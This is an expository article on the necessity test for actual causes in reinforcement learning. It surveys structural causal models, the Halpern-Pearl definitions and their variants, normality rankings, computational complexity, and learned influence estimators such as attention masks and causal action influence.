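# The necessity test for actual causes in reinforcement learning, and how it is enforced

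## Causes of particular events in reinforcement learning

An actual cause is an event that brought about a particular outcome in a particular situation. "The robot's push moved this block" identifies an actual cause, whereas "pushing moves blocks" is a general causal claim that is true whether or not anyone pushes anything today. Definitions of actual causation usually include a necessity test, under which an event counts as a cause of an outcome only if changing the event could have changed the outcome. Since about 2020, reinforcement learning researchers have tried to automate this test for simulated robots and simple games. This is difficult because the test depends on states that never occurred, while the available data mostly record states that did.

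### The agent and its environment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

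The standard formal description of this setting is the Markov decision process. *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Chuck, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$, which is the chance that the environment moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state therefore has to include anything from the past that still matters, such as how fast an object is moving.

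Suppose a robot must push a block to a marked spot in a room with ten other objects. The room's state is a long list of numbers, and it helps to split the list into state factors, usually one per object, each holding that object's position and velocity. The room then has twelve factors, one each for the robot, the block and the ten other objects. A Markov decision process whose state is split this way is called factored. In most work on actual causes in reinforcement learning, the split is given and the question is which factors at one time step caused another factor's next state. That next state, here usually the block's, is called the outcome.

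### General structure and single transitions

Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, use two graphs to distinguish general from particular causation. The global graph has arrows from the action and every factor at one time step to every factor at the next, because any two objects might collide at some point, and even an unlikely collision requires an arrow. With twelve factors and an action, that makes 156 arrows. This graph is correct but nearly useless for working out what mattered at a particular moment. While the robot crosses empty floor, only 13 of the arrows represent an actual influence: each object's state affects its own next state, and the action affects the robot. The local causal graph keeps only the arrows that apply in the current state. When the robot reaches the block, arrows from the robot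 and the action to the block appear in this graph, and they may disappear a second later.

Many causal methods in reinforcement learning use only a global causal graph. In *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments*, Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) argue that such methods often bring little benefit because they encode how actions affect the state in general but not how a specific action affected a specific state.

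Knowing the causes of particular events would help an agent explore. An untrained robot moves at random, and most of its movements never touch the block it is meant to move. Seitzer and colleagues give the agent a bonus for reaching states in which its action can influence the object. In their simulated manipulation tasks, the agent quickly learned useful behaviour, even with no reward for the task itself.

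Knowing what caused a particular event would also help in choosing which experience to learn from. Hindsight relabelling, a common trick in tasks with a goal, treats the outcome of a failed attempt as if it had been the goal, so that the agent has some reward to learn from. Chuck, Feng and colleagues point out a problem with this when a robot has to push a block in a large room. In many early attempts the robot never reaches the block, so the block ends where it began, and relabelling counts these attempts as successes. An agent that trains on them learns to leave the block alone. They therefore keep only the attempts in which the agent pushed the block. Checking whether the object moved would not work as a general filter, because in robot air hockey, another of their tasks, the puck slides whether or not the robot has touched it.

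Data augmentation, which creates extra training data from existing recordings, also requires knowing which objects influence each other. Suppose a robot pushes a block in one corner while a ball rolls in another. Neither affects the other during that step, so one can replace the ball's motion with its motion from a different recording and get a transition that never happened but could have. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) proposed this technique. It is safe only if the new arrangement doesn't change which objects influence each other. If the ball is pasted into the block's path, the recorded motions no longer fit together. *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2024) acknowledges that its own version of the method can fail in this way.

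The remaining use, explaining behaviour, is closest to everyday talk of causes. The survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II with a causal model attached. The system can explain that the agent builds supply depots rather than barracks because depots do more to increase the number of units and buildings destroyed. The algorithms in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) search for the actual causes of safety violations in two standard control problems, Mountain Car and Lunar Lander, and in a simulated F-16 autopilot. In *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, Herlau (2022) applied the idea to training by requiring that the agent not be the actual cause of harm, but tested this only on a toy dilemma.

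### Structural causal models

All of this needs a precise meaning for "what would have happened". The usual source is the structural causal model, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In the definition that Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give, such a model has four parts:

- the variables of interest, such as the positions of objects;
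- background variables, which affect the variables of interest but have their values fixed outside the model;
- one equation for each variable of interest, which sets its value from other variables and background variables;
- a probability distribution over the background variables.

An intervention replaces one of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. For example, to model someone placing the block at position 5, we replace the equation that normally sets the block's position with "position = 5".

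Overriding a variable's equation to set its value is different from selecting the records in which the variable happened to have that value. Bareinboim and colleagues show this with a clinic that offers treatments 0 and 1. The patients' ages are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The physicians give treatment 0 to everyone aged 0.8 or more and treatment 1 to everyone else. A patient recovers under treatment 0 if younger than 0.4, and under treatment 1 if younger than, say, 0.2. In the clinic's records, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, since all of them are too old, while 25% of those on treatment 1 do. But if everyone were given the same treatment, 40% would recover under treatment 0 and 20% under treatment 1. An agent that learned from the records without knowing the patients' ages would therefore pick treatment 1, the worse one.

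For the difference between an intervention and a counterfactual, a smaller world is enough. Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues use one that can be checked by hand. A mover stands at position $m$ on a line and an obstacle at position $o$. At each step the mover tries to go one place to the right, and it succeeds unless the obstacle is exactly there. Their version has no chance in it, so add a background variable $u$, which equals 1 if the mover's wheels grip the floor (probability 0.9) and 0 if they slip. The equation for the mover's next position $m'$ is then

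$$m' = m + u \ \text{ if } o \neq m+1, \qquad m' = m \ \text{ if } o = m+1.$$

Suppose the observed state is $m = 1$, $o = 0$, and the mover ends at $m' = 2$.

The first case is an intervention on a fresh trial, in which someone lifts the mover to position 2 before the step begins and leaves the obstacle at 0. Nobody knows yet whether the wheels will grip, so the mover ends at 3 with probability 0.9 and stays at 2 with probability 0.1.

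A counterfactual question is about a trial that has already happened, such as where the mover would have ended up if it had started at 2. The mover advanced, so the wheels must have gripped, and $u = 1$. We keep that value, change $m$ to 2, leave $o$ at 0, and recompute, which gives $m' = 3$, this time with certainty. The pair $m = 2$, $o = 0$ is a counterfactual state, a state that did not occur and is made by changing some factors of the observed state and holding the others fixed. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines counterfactuals by the same procedure and names its steps abduction (infer the background values from what happened), action (override the equation) and prediction (recompute).

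If we instead move the obstacle to 2, with $m = 1$ and $u = 1$, the mover is stuck and $m' = 1$. So a different obstacle position would have changed the outcome, even though the real obstacle was behind the mover the whole time. Definitions of actual cause differ on whether this makes the obstacle's position a cause of the step.

A Markov decision process does not contain enough information to answer every question of this kind. Its transition probabilities give how often each next state follows, and Bareinboim and colleagues stress that this describes only one layer of what a structural causal model covers. In a second version of the mover's world, each position has its own patch of floor, and each patch independently has the same 0.9 chance of gripping. Every transition probability is the same as before. But a good grip at position 1 now gives no information about the patch at position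 2, so the answer to "what if it had started at 2?" drops from certainty to 0.9. The two versions cannot be distinguished with any amount of transition data. If the environment has no randomness, the difficulty disappears, because there are no background values to infer and the equations alone determine the counterfactual outcome for the changed state.

### What an actual cause must satisfy

Besides requiring that the candidate event and the outcome both happened, the general framework that Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues take from earlier work on actual causation makes three demands:

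- **Necessity.** Some other value of the candidate would not have been enough to produce the observed outcome.
- **Sufficiency.** The candidate, together with whatever else is held fixed, does bring about the observed outcome.
- **Minimality.** No smaller part of the candidate meets the other demands by itself.

The mover's starting position meets all of these conditions. Starting at 2 would have led to 3 instead of 2. Starting at 1, with a good grip and the obstacle at 0, does lead to 2. A single variable also has no smaller part that could be the cause. If the proposed cause were "the mover's position and the colour of the walls", minimality would exclude the walls. Definitions differ in how they define necessity and in which other variables one may hold at their actual values during the test.

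Even in this rough form, the necessity test has odd consequences. Seitzer and colleagues discuss a robot arm that is close to an object and moves away without touching it. By the test, moving away caused the object to stay put, because some other action would have touched the object and shifted it. This is a general problem. If any two available actions lead to different outcomes, then every action passes the test, because at least one alternative would have given a different result. Seitzer and colleagues conclude that the test cannot identify which individual actions were causes, so they instead detect whether the agent has any influence over the object in the current state. That is probably good enough for an exploration bonus, but it doesn't establish that a particular push moved a particular block.

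### One outcome per situation

An agent in a real room can't work out the counterfactual outcome from a known equation, as anyone can in the mover's world. It saw only one next state follow from one state and one action. It has no record of the same situation with the obstacle somewhere else, and it can't go back and try it.

With a simulator, a researcher can restore the state, move the obstacle and run the step again. This is the cleanest way to get an answer, but it doesn't scale well. Positions and velocities are continuous, so nobody can test every counterfactual state of a room with twelve objects. Many tasks also have no accurate simulator.

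The usual substitute is a forward model, a learned function (nearly always a neural network) that predicts the next state, or one factor of it, from the current state and action. Training adjusts the network to reduce the error between its predictions and recorded transitions. To test whether the obstacle mattered, a researcher compares the model's prediction for the observed state with its prediction for the same state with the obstacle moved. Chuck, Feng and colleagues use a version of this test that removes an object altogether.

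The recordings can confirm the prediction for the observed state, but they can be used to check the prediction for the changed state only if a similar state appears elsewhere in the data. If the obstacle sat behind the mover in every recording, a forward model that ignores the obstacle would fit the data as well as the true equation does. With the obstacle at 2 and the mover at 1, that model would still predict that the mover will probably advance, even though it cannot move.

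## The necessity condition in definitions of actual cause, from 2001

### The but-for test

The simplest necessity test is the one that courts use. An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if both happened and, but for the event, the outcome would not have happened. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, writes this in the language of structural causal models. Let $M$ be the model, $u$ the values of its background variables, and $[X \leftarrow x']$ an intervention that sets the variable $X$ to $x'$. Then $X = x$ is a but-for cause of the outcome $\varphi$ if both occurred and, for at least one other value $x'$,

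$$(M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x']\,\neg\varphi .$$

In words, setting $X$ to $x'$ in this model, with these background values, prevents $\varphi$.

The but-for test works well when the causes had to act together. Halpern's example is a forest that burns down after an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes a tree. If both were needed to start the fire, removing either one would have prevented it, so both are but-for causes. If either alone would have been enough, the test fails, because removing only one would not have prevented the fire, so neither is a but-for cause.

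The same thing happens when one cause acts before another can. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw caused the bottle to shatter, even though Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later if she hadn't thrown.

Some researchers still prefer the but-for test because it is simple. Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, use it to define causes in histories of actions. They delete one or more actions from the start of the history, remove any later action that has become impossible, and check whether the outcome still occurs. Suppose a robot picks up a fragile object C and drops it, then picks up a sturdier object D, makes it brittle by rapid cooling, and drops that too. Deleting the first two actions leaves C whole, so those actions caused C to break. But if the outcome is "at least one object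 is broken", it still occurs without them, because the robot still breaks D.

### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a repair in 2001, which was to run the but-for test in a variant of the actual situation. In the forest, suppose that nobody dropped a match. The fire then does depend on the lightning. Allowing every variant would let in far too many causes, so much of the definition consists of limits on which variants count. Let $V$ be the set of all variables of interest, and let the candidate cause $X$ be one or more of them. Then $X = x$ is an actual cause of $\varphi$ if it meets these conditions:

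- AC1: $(M,u) \models X = x \wedge \varphi$. The candidate and the outcome both happened.
- AC2(a), necessity: we can divide $V$ into two sets $Z$ and $W$, with $X$ in $Z$, and find values $x'$ and $w$ such that $(M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x', W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$. With $W$ held at $w$, changing the candidate prevents the outcome.
- AC2(b), sufficiency: for every subset $Z'$ of $Z$, $(M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x, W \leftarrow w, Z' \leftarrow z^*]\,\varphi$, where $z^*$ stands for the actual values. With $W$ still held at $w$, the candidate's real value brings the outcome about, even if we also reset any of the remaining variables to what they really were.
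- AC3, minimality: no smaller part of $X$ meets AC1 and AC2.

AC2(a) allows values $w$ that did not occur, which turned out to be too permissive. Hopkins and Pearl showed the problem in 2003 with a prisoner who dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and fires his own gun. A loads B's gun, but B doesn't shoot and C does. If B had shot and C had not, the prisoner's death would have depended on whether A loaded the gun, so the 2001 definition counts A's loading as a cause of the death even though C's gun killed the prisoner.

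Halpern and Pearl's 2005 revision blocks this by strengthening AC2(b) to require that the outcome also occur whenever only some of the variables in $W$ take their altered values. B did not actually shoot, so if only C's action is changed and he doesn't shoot either, the prisoner lives and A's loading fails the test.

Halpern's 2015 version, the modified definition, is much simpler, because it allows only values that really occurred. It requires a witness set $W$, with actual values $w^*$, and an alternative value $x'$ such that

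$$(M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x', W \leftarrow w^*]\,\neg\varphi .$$

This makes a separate sufficiency condition unnecessary. If $X$ and $W$ both have their actual values, nothing has changed, so the outcome still occurs.

The rock-throwing case shows how the witness set works. Write $ST$ and $BT$ for Suzy's and Billy's throws, $SH$ and $BH$ for their rocks hitting the bottle, and $BS$ for the bottle shattering. Each variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The model needs the two "hits" variables because, with only the throws and the shattering, Suzy and Billy would play identical roles. The equations are

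$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = BT \wedge \neg SH, \qquad BS = SH \vee BH,$$

so Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock hasn't already hit.

| Change | Held at its actual value | $SH$ | $BH$ | $BS$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | $BH = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw | Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |

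Suzy's throw passes the test only if we hold "Billy's rock does not hit" fixed. Billy's throw fails whichever other variables we hold at their actual values, because Suzy's rock hits whatever he does. The scenario that makes Suzy a cause is peculiar, because Billy's accurate rock reaches an intact bottle and does not hit it. Halpern's justification is that people who blame Suzy and not Billy point to what actually happened, which is that her rock hit and his did not.

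The modified definition is the strictest of the three. Halpern proves that any part of a cause under it is a cause under both earlier definitions, but the converse is false. In the forest fire example where either the lightning or the match was enough, the 2001 and 2005 definitions count each event as a cause. The modified definition counts only the pair as a cause, so each event is just part of one. Halpern suggests that people often mean such "parts of causes" when they talk about causes in ordinary speech.

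The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Halpern adds three variables to the forest model, for "lightning only", "match only" and "both". If the first two are held at 0, the lightning now passes the necessity test by itself, although nothing about the forest has changed.

In the one-step models common in reinforcement learning, changing one factor's current value doesn't affect the other factors' current values. Holding those factors fixed in a witness set therefore adds nothing, and for a single factor the modified definition reduces to the but-for test. The problem with redundant causes then returns. If two robots push a block together and either could have moved it just as far alone, neither robot's position is a cause by itself.

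### Contrastive necessity and two kinds of sufficiency

In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) complains that researchers had been revising these definitions one counterexample at a time. He returns to an idea Pearl started from, that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Both "necessary" and "sufficient" can mean several things, so he defines each variant separately and combines them into twelve definitions of actual cause.

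Two kinds of sufficiency matter most here. $X = x$ is weakly sufficient for $Y = y$ if setting $X$ to $x$ yields $Y = y$ when we leave all other variables to their own equations. It is directly sufficient if $Y = y$ follows no matter what values we force on all the other variables. Beckers first requires this for every possible setting of the background variables, then gives "actual" versions that require it only for the setting that occurred:

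$$\text{actual weak:}\quad (M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x]\;Y = y$$

$$\text{actual direct:}\quad (M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x, C \leftarrow c]\;Y = y \ \text{ for every } c,$$

where $C$ contains every variable of interest except $X$ and $Y$. When Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues write "weak sufficiency", they mean the actual version.

Contrastive necessity requires an alternative value $x'$ such that $X = x'$, together with the witness set at its actual values, is not sufficient for the outcome. Beckers also considers minimal necessity, which removes the candidate without replacing it and requires that the witness set not be sufficient by itself. Minimal necessity cannot be satisfied in combination with actual weak sufficiency, because holding some variables at their actual values and leaving the rest alone reproduces what happened, including the outcome. Beckers proves that contrastive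 necessity combined with actual weak sufficiency is equivalent to the modified Halpern-Pearl definition.

Changing the kind of sufficiency can change who counts as a cause, even if the necessity condition stays the same. Beckers discusses a case from Rosenberg and Glymour (2018) in which a gang leader orders a murder and takes part in it, shooting at the same moment as his obedient followers. Any one shot would have killed the victim. The leader is a but-for cause because his followers would not have shot if he had held back. No single follower is a but-for cause, since the victim would have died anyway. Under the modified definition, a follower isn't even part of a joint cause, because the leader passes on his own and minimality removes the follower. Rosenberg and Glymour call this result morally intolerable.

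Under direct sufficiency, the follower counts as a cause, because his shooting guarantees the death whatever anyone else does, and his not shooting doesn't guarantee it. But direct sufficiency doesn't work as a general definition, because it can only pick out variables that appear in the outcome's equation. Beckers therefore prefers strong sufficiency, which allows a chain of directly sufficient steps. In a one-step model, any factor that affects the outcome does so directly, so the two definitions agree.

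### One favourable counterfactual is enough

In all these definitions, contrastive necessity requires only one alternative value that would have changed the outcome, even if that value is far-fetched. Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues illustrate this weakness with a small world they call the discrete 1D pusher. A pusher and an obstacle each occupy a position from 0 to 1000, and a block starts at 500. The pusher tries to move two places to the right, taking the block with it if the block is in the way.

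| Pusher starts at | Obstacle at | Block ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 499 | Anywhere but 501 | 501 |
| 499 | 501 | 500 |
| 500 | Anywhere but 501 or 502 | 502 |
| 500 | 501 | 500 |
| 500 | 502 | 501 |
| Anywhere else | Anywhere | 500 |

Suppose the pusher starts at 499 and the obstacle is at 200, so the block ends at 501. The obstacle is about 300 places behind the pusher. But if the obstacle had been at 501, it would have stopped the push, and the block would have stayed at 500. That one alternative satisfies the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, with an empty witness set. The minimality condition doesn't exclude the obstacle either.

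Direct sufficiency gives the same answer. We put the pusher's position in the witness set. The obstacle at 200 and the pusher at 499 then guarantee that the block ends at 501, but moving the obstacle to 501 removes that guarantee.

Contrastive necessity counts both the obstacle and the pusher as causes, even though only one of 1,000 other positions for the obstacle would change the outcome, compared with all 1,000 other starting positions for the pusher. In a room with many objects, nearly every object is therefore a cause of every successful push, since it could have been in front of the block. Such a list is of almost no use to an agent deciding what to attend to.

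Another example from Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues shows that distance is not the underlying problem. A chatbot repeats whatever its user types, and an engineer has 1,000 possible actions, one of which crashes the chatbot. When the chatbot repeats something offensive, the definition counts the engineer as a cause for not having crashed it. The user is also a cause, so the definition doesn't put all the blame on the engineer. But a reinforcement learning agent that had the engineer's job and was penalized for every offensive output it caused would learn to crash the chatbot.

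Philosophers call this difficulty the Queen of England problem. Suppose you neglect to water your flowers and they wither. They would have lived if the Queen had watered them, so the but-for test counts her failure to water them as a cause, just like yours. Almost nobody accepts this. Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the distant obstacle raises the same problem, since it could have made a difference much as the Queen could have.

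### Ranking states by normality

The usual response is to exclude counterfactuals that are too abnormal. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) concluded that structural equations alone cannot settle what is a cause, and he added a theory of defaults, which are assumptions about what normally happens. He and Christopher Hitchcock later turned this into a ranking of possible worlds. A counterfactual world can be used to show that something is a cause only if it is at least as normal as the actual world. On any sensible ranking, a world in which the Queen waters your flowers is less normal than one in which she doesn't, so her failure to water them is not a cause. Your failure to water them is still a cause, because a world in which you do so is normal.

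The ranking also helps with cases that the modified definition gets wrong without it. In one that Halpern takes from Hitchcock, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin who wants to make the bodyguard look good then poisons the coffee, but only because the antidote is there. The victim survives. If we hold the poisoning fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote is a cause of survival under all three Halpern-Pearl definitions. Most people would disagree, since without the antidote there would have been no poison. The definitions count the antidote as a cause by considering a world where the assassin poisons the coffee without it, contrary to his motives. Halpern argues that this world is much less normal than the actual one, so it should not count.

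For the pusher, someone would have to specify how normal each position of the obstacle is. If normality meant frequency, and the obstacle were equally likely to be anywhere, then position 501 would be as normal as position 200 and the ranking would exclude nothing. Position 501 is a problem because it is the only position that matters, and knowing that requires already knowing when the obstacle affects the block.

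Ranking states is harder in continuous environments, because there are infinitely many of them and any exact position may have probability zero. Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that writing such an ordering by hand is impractical when the dynamics are complex, and that there is no guidance in earlier work on how to learn one. They propose replacing the ranking with invariant preimages, sets of states within which some factors make no difference to the outcome. They also suggest α-necessity, which requires more than one favourable alternative.

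### How hard the definitions are to check

Deciding whether something is an actual cause can take a lot of computation, even when the equations are known and the variables have finitely many values. Halpern proves that for a single candidate event, this problem is NP-complete under the modified definition. A computer can quickly check a proposed witness set and alternative value by solving the equations, but no known method finds them quickly in every case.

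His proof turns a standard hard problem into a question about causes. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of the yes-or-no variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$ makes a given logical formula true. In his model, every $X_i$ copies $X_0$, and the outcome $Y$ is 1 only if $X_0$ is 1 and the formula is true. Everything starts at 0. When $X_0$ is set to 1, the variables in the witness set stay at 0 and the rest switch to 1, so choosing a witness set amounts to choosing an assignment. Therefore, $X_0 = 0$ is a cause of $Y = 0$ exactly when some assignment makes the formula true.

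Joint causes are harder to verify, because minimality also requires showing that no smaller part of the cause meets the other conditions. The problem is then complete for $D_1^P$, a class that combines an NP problem with the complement of one. Deciding causation is harder still under the earlier definitions, because AC2(b) adds a check over every subset of variables to the search for a witness. It is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete under the 2001 definition and $D_2^P$-complete under the 2005 one. Both classes are one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

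These are worst cases, but checking can be slow in small models too. Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, a technical report from Columbia University, timed checkers for several definitions on random models with yes-or-no variables. Their checker for the modified definition exceeded a ten-second limit beyond about 12 variables. The checker for their own definition took a median of under a second at 20 variables when no variable had more than three direct causes. They prove that its running time grows only polynomially with the number of variables if the number of direct causes and the length of causal chains stay bounded.

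One-step models don't require a search for witness sets when the candidate is a single factor, but they still require a search over alternative values. That search takes up to 1,000 runs of the equations for the obstacle, and up to a million for the pusher and obstacle changed together. Halpern's proofs assume that each variable has finitely many values, so they don't cover continuous positions.

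### Switches that only reroute

Holding variables fixed can also turn something that made no difference into a cause. Lee and Bareinboim describe a switch $S$ that sends current through one of two circuits, with a light that is on if either circuit is live:

$$C_1 = S, \qquad C_2 = \neg S, \qquad Y = C_1 \vee C_2 .$$

The light is on whichever way the switch is set, so the switch position is not a but-for cause. Suppose $S = 1$, so the second circuit is dead. If we hold that circuit dead and flip the switch, the first circuit goes dead too and the light goes out. Under the modified definition, the switch position therefore caused the light to be on. Lee and Bareinboim object that the switch only determined which circuit produced an inevitable outcome.

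Awkwardly, the same manoeuvre makes Suzy's throw a cause, since we hold the backup route inactive in both cases. Lee and Bareinboim describe how the cases differ using the philosopher Ned Hall's distinction between dependence (the outcome would have changed) and production (influence passed from cause to effect through intermediate events). A 2018 definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens adds a production test and rejects the switch as a cause, but it also rejects Suzy's throw.

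Defenders of dependence can reply that the problem is the choice of variables. In Halpern's example, an engineer flips a railway switch so that a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left, but the tracks rejoin further on. If a single variable records which track the train takes, flipping the switch is not a cause of the train's arrival under any of the three Halpern-Pearl definitions. If the variables record whether each track is blocked, it is still not a cause under the modified definition. It becomes a cause only if separate variables record "went left" and "went right", because we can then set the switch to the left and hold "went left" at 0. For that model, Halpern appeals to normality, arguing that a train that fails to go left when the switch points left is less normal than what actually happened.

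That reply is hard to apply consistently. Suzy's throw counts as a cause only because the definition considers a world in which Billy's accurate rock fails to hit an intact bottle, and that world seems just as abnormal as the one with the disobedient train. Anyone ranking worlds by normality would need a reason to treat the two differently. Lee and Bareinboim prefer to keep normality out of the basic definition, so it is clear which verdicts come from the equations and which from judgments about what is normal.

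Lee and Bareinboim's definition instead restricts the witness set to variables that would keep their actual values if the candidate cause changed. Flipping the switch changes both circuits, so neither can go in the witness set, and the switch fails. Billy's throw doesn't depend on Suzy's, so we may include it, and the definition lets us set it to 0 even though he did throw. The bottle then survives if Suzy doesn't throw. Her throw also meets two further conditions, that every intermediate event on the path is itself a cause and that the candidate's alternative value would not bring about the outcome in the same sense. The definition still needs variables for whose rock hits. Lee and Bareinboim concede that without them, Suzy's throw has the same structure as a switch and fails.

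This dispute hardly matters within a single time step, because the model has no intermediate circuits or tracks to hold fixed. A factor that only reroutes the outcome fails the but-for test. But the distant obstacle also satisfies Lee and Bareinboim's definition. Moving it to 501 changes where the block ends, the obstacle acts on the block directly, and an obstacle at 501 does not bring about the observed outcome. They accept the same kind of verdict for a gardener who fails to water a plant, and leave any further sorting of causes to a normality ranking added to the definition.

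## Early counterfactual tests on learned models, 2020 to 2023

Before 2024, most reinforcement learning researchers who wanted to know which factors influenced which others trained a forward model and used a shortcut to guess whether changing one factor would have changed another's next state, rather than using the formal definitions of actual cause. Some tried other actions in the model, some measured its response to tiny changes in its inputs, and some compared its predictions with and without a factor. Most of these shortcuts need a threshold, because a neural network's output nearly always responds slightly to every input.

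### Recombining recorded transitions

*Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* uses a test of influence to decide when one recording of an object's motion can safely replace another. Its definition of influence is close to contrastive necessity, but restricted to a chosen set of states and actions, $L$. Factor $i$ influences factor $j$ within $L$ if two members of $L$ differ only in factor $i$ and, with the same background values, lead to different next values of $j$. This definition gives the global graph when $L$ contains every possible state and action, but if $L$ contains only states in which a robot's two arms are far apart, neither arm influences the other.

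The choice of $L$ therefore settles which counterfactual states count. Pitis, Creager and Garg use a small neighbourhood of the observed state and action. They record the result as a mask, a table with a one wherever a current factor or action influences a next factor and a zero elsewhere. The algorithm then combines two recorded transitions as follows:

1. Compute the mask for each transition, and sort the objects into groups that don't influence each other.
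2. Choose a group that is separate in both transitions, and copy its recorded motion from the second transition into the first.
3. Compute the mask for the new arrangement, and discard it if the copied group is no longer separate.

The last step is meant to detect a ball pasted into a block's path. The method also assumes that each group obeys the same equations in both recordings, which can't be confirmed from the masks. Pitis, Creager and Garg give the example of two rooms, one of them icy. The floor never varies within a room, so it doesn't show up as an influence on movement there, but a slide recorded on the ice would be wrong in the other room.

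If 80% of 2,000 transitions with four objects involve no collision, recombination can produce up to $1600^4$ combinations, or about 6.5 trillion.

In the main test of a learned mask, an agent had to learn a version of the video game Pong from a fixed set of recordings. With 25,000 recorded transitions, the agent's success rate was 13.2%. Adding an equal number of recombined transitions raised it to 43.8%. With 250,000 recorded transitions, the gain was smaller, from 78.2% to 85.0%. Pitis, Creager and Garg estimate that recombination helped about as much as doubling the real data.

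Recombination also roughly doubled learning speed in two simulated robot tasks, pushing a block and sliding two pucks. However, these experiments replaced the learned mask with a handwritten rule that objects more than 10 cm apart don't influence each other, so the results support recombination but aren't evidence that a network can find the influences.

### Why attention is not necessity

The learned masks in Pong came from a transformer, a kind of neural network that combines its inputs using attention weights. Pitis, Creager and Garg trained it to predict the next state. In each layer, the output for object $i$ is

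$$y_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,V(x_j),$$

where $x_j$ is the input for object $j$, $V$ is a learned function, and the weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and sum to 1 over $j$. Multiplying the layers' weight tables together gives a score for each pair of objects. A score above a threshold $\tau$ counts as an influence. They set $\tau$ to 0.02 in Pong, by inspection. In Spriteworld, an environment of bouncing shapes, they set it to 0.05 after checking against the true influences on held-out data.

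This takes little compute, because the scores come from one run of the network on the observed state. But the method never runs the network on a counterfactual state, and a weight in the observed state doesn't determine what would happen in another one. Suppose the network gives a wall a weight of 0.6 when predicting a ball's motion, but $V$ returns zero for every position of the wall and the weights don't depend on that position either. Moving the wall then doesn't change the prediction, despite the wall's large weight. The opposite error is also possible, since a distant wall might have a weight of 0.01 that would rise to 0.9 if the wall stood in the ball's path.

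Because attention weights sum to 1, a network has to give positive weight to at least one object even if none of them affects the outcome.

Pitis, Creager and Garg treat the product of the attention weights as an approximation to the network's derivatives, which measure how much its output responds to small changes in its input. For a simpler kind of network, they prove that a similar product, using the absolute values of the connection strengths, is an upper bound on the derivatives. If the bound is zero, a small change in the input has no effect, but if it is positive, the change may or may not have one. The proof doesn't apply to attention weights, because $V$ may change so quickly with its input that an input with a small weight still has a large effect.

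How well attention works seems to depend heavily on the environment. Pitis, Creager and Garg found that it identified influences almost perfectly in Spriteworld. Seitzer and colleagues then tested how well it detected whether a robot's action could influence an object. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Attention averaged 0.42 in a simple sliding task and 0.46 when a robot arm had to pick up an object. *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, the 2024 successor to the recombination method, uses Seitzer and colleagues' measure instead of attention.

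### Trying other actions

That measure, causal action influence, does consider alternatives explicitly. It keeps the state fixed and asks how much the prediction for object $j$ depends on which action the agent takes:

$$C_j(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s'_j \mid s,a)\,\big\|\,p(s'_j \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

Here $p(s'_j \mid s,a)$ is the distribution of the object's next state after action $a$, and $p(s'_j \mid s)$ is the average of these distributions over all actions. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are the same. $C_j(s)$ is the divergence of the first distribution from the second, averaged over actions. This is the conditional mutual information between the action and the object's next state, given the current state.

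To estimate an action's influence on an object, Seitzer and colleagues train a forward model that predicts a normal distribution for the object's next state. They draw 64 actions uniformly from the agent's full range, regardless of its policy. They pair each action with the observed state to form a counterfactual, run the model on it, and compare the prediction with the average of all 64. They prove that uniform sampling is enough in principle, because any policy that gives every action some probability leads to the same result for whether influence is present.

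Unlike contrastive necessity, the measure also depends on how many alternative actions change the outcome. If half the actions lead to one outcome and half to a clearly different one, $C_j(s)$ is about 0.69. If only one action in 1,000 changes the outcome, it is about 0.008. In the chatbot example, a random sample of 64 of the engineer's 1,000 actions would miss the crash 94% of the time, and the estimated influence would then be about zero. A threshold on this measure therefore works somewhat like α-necessity, although it was not designed for that purpose.

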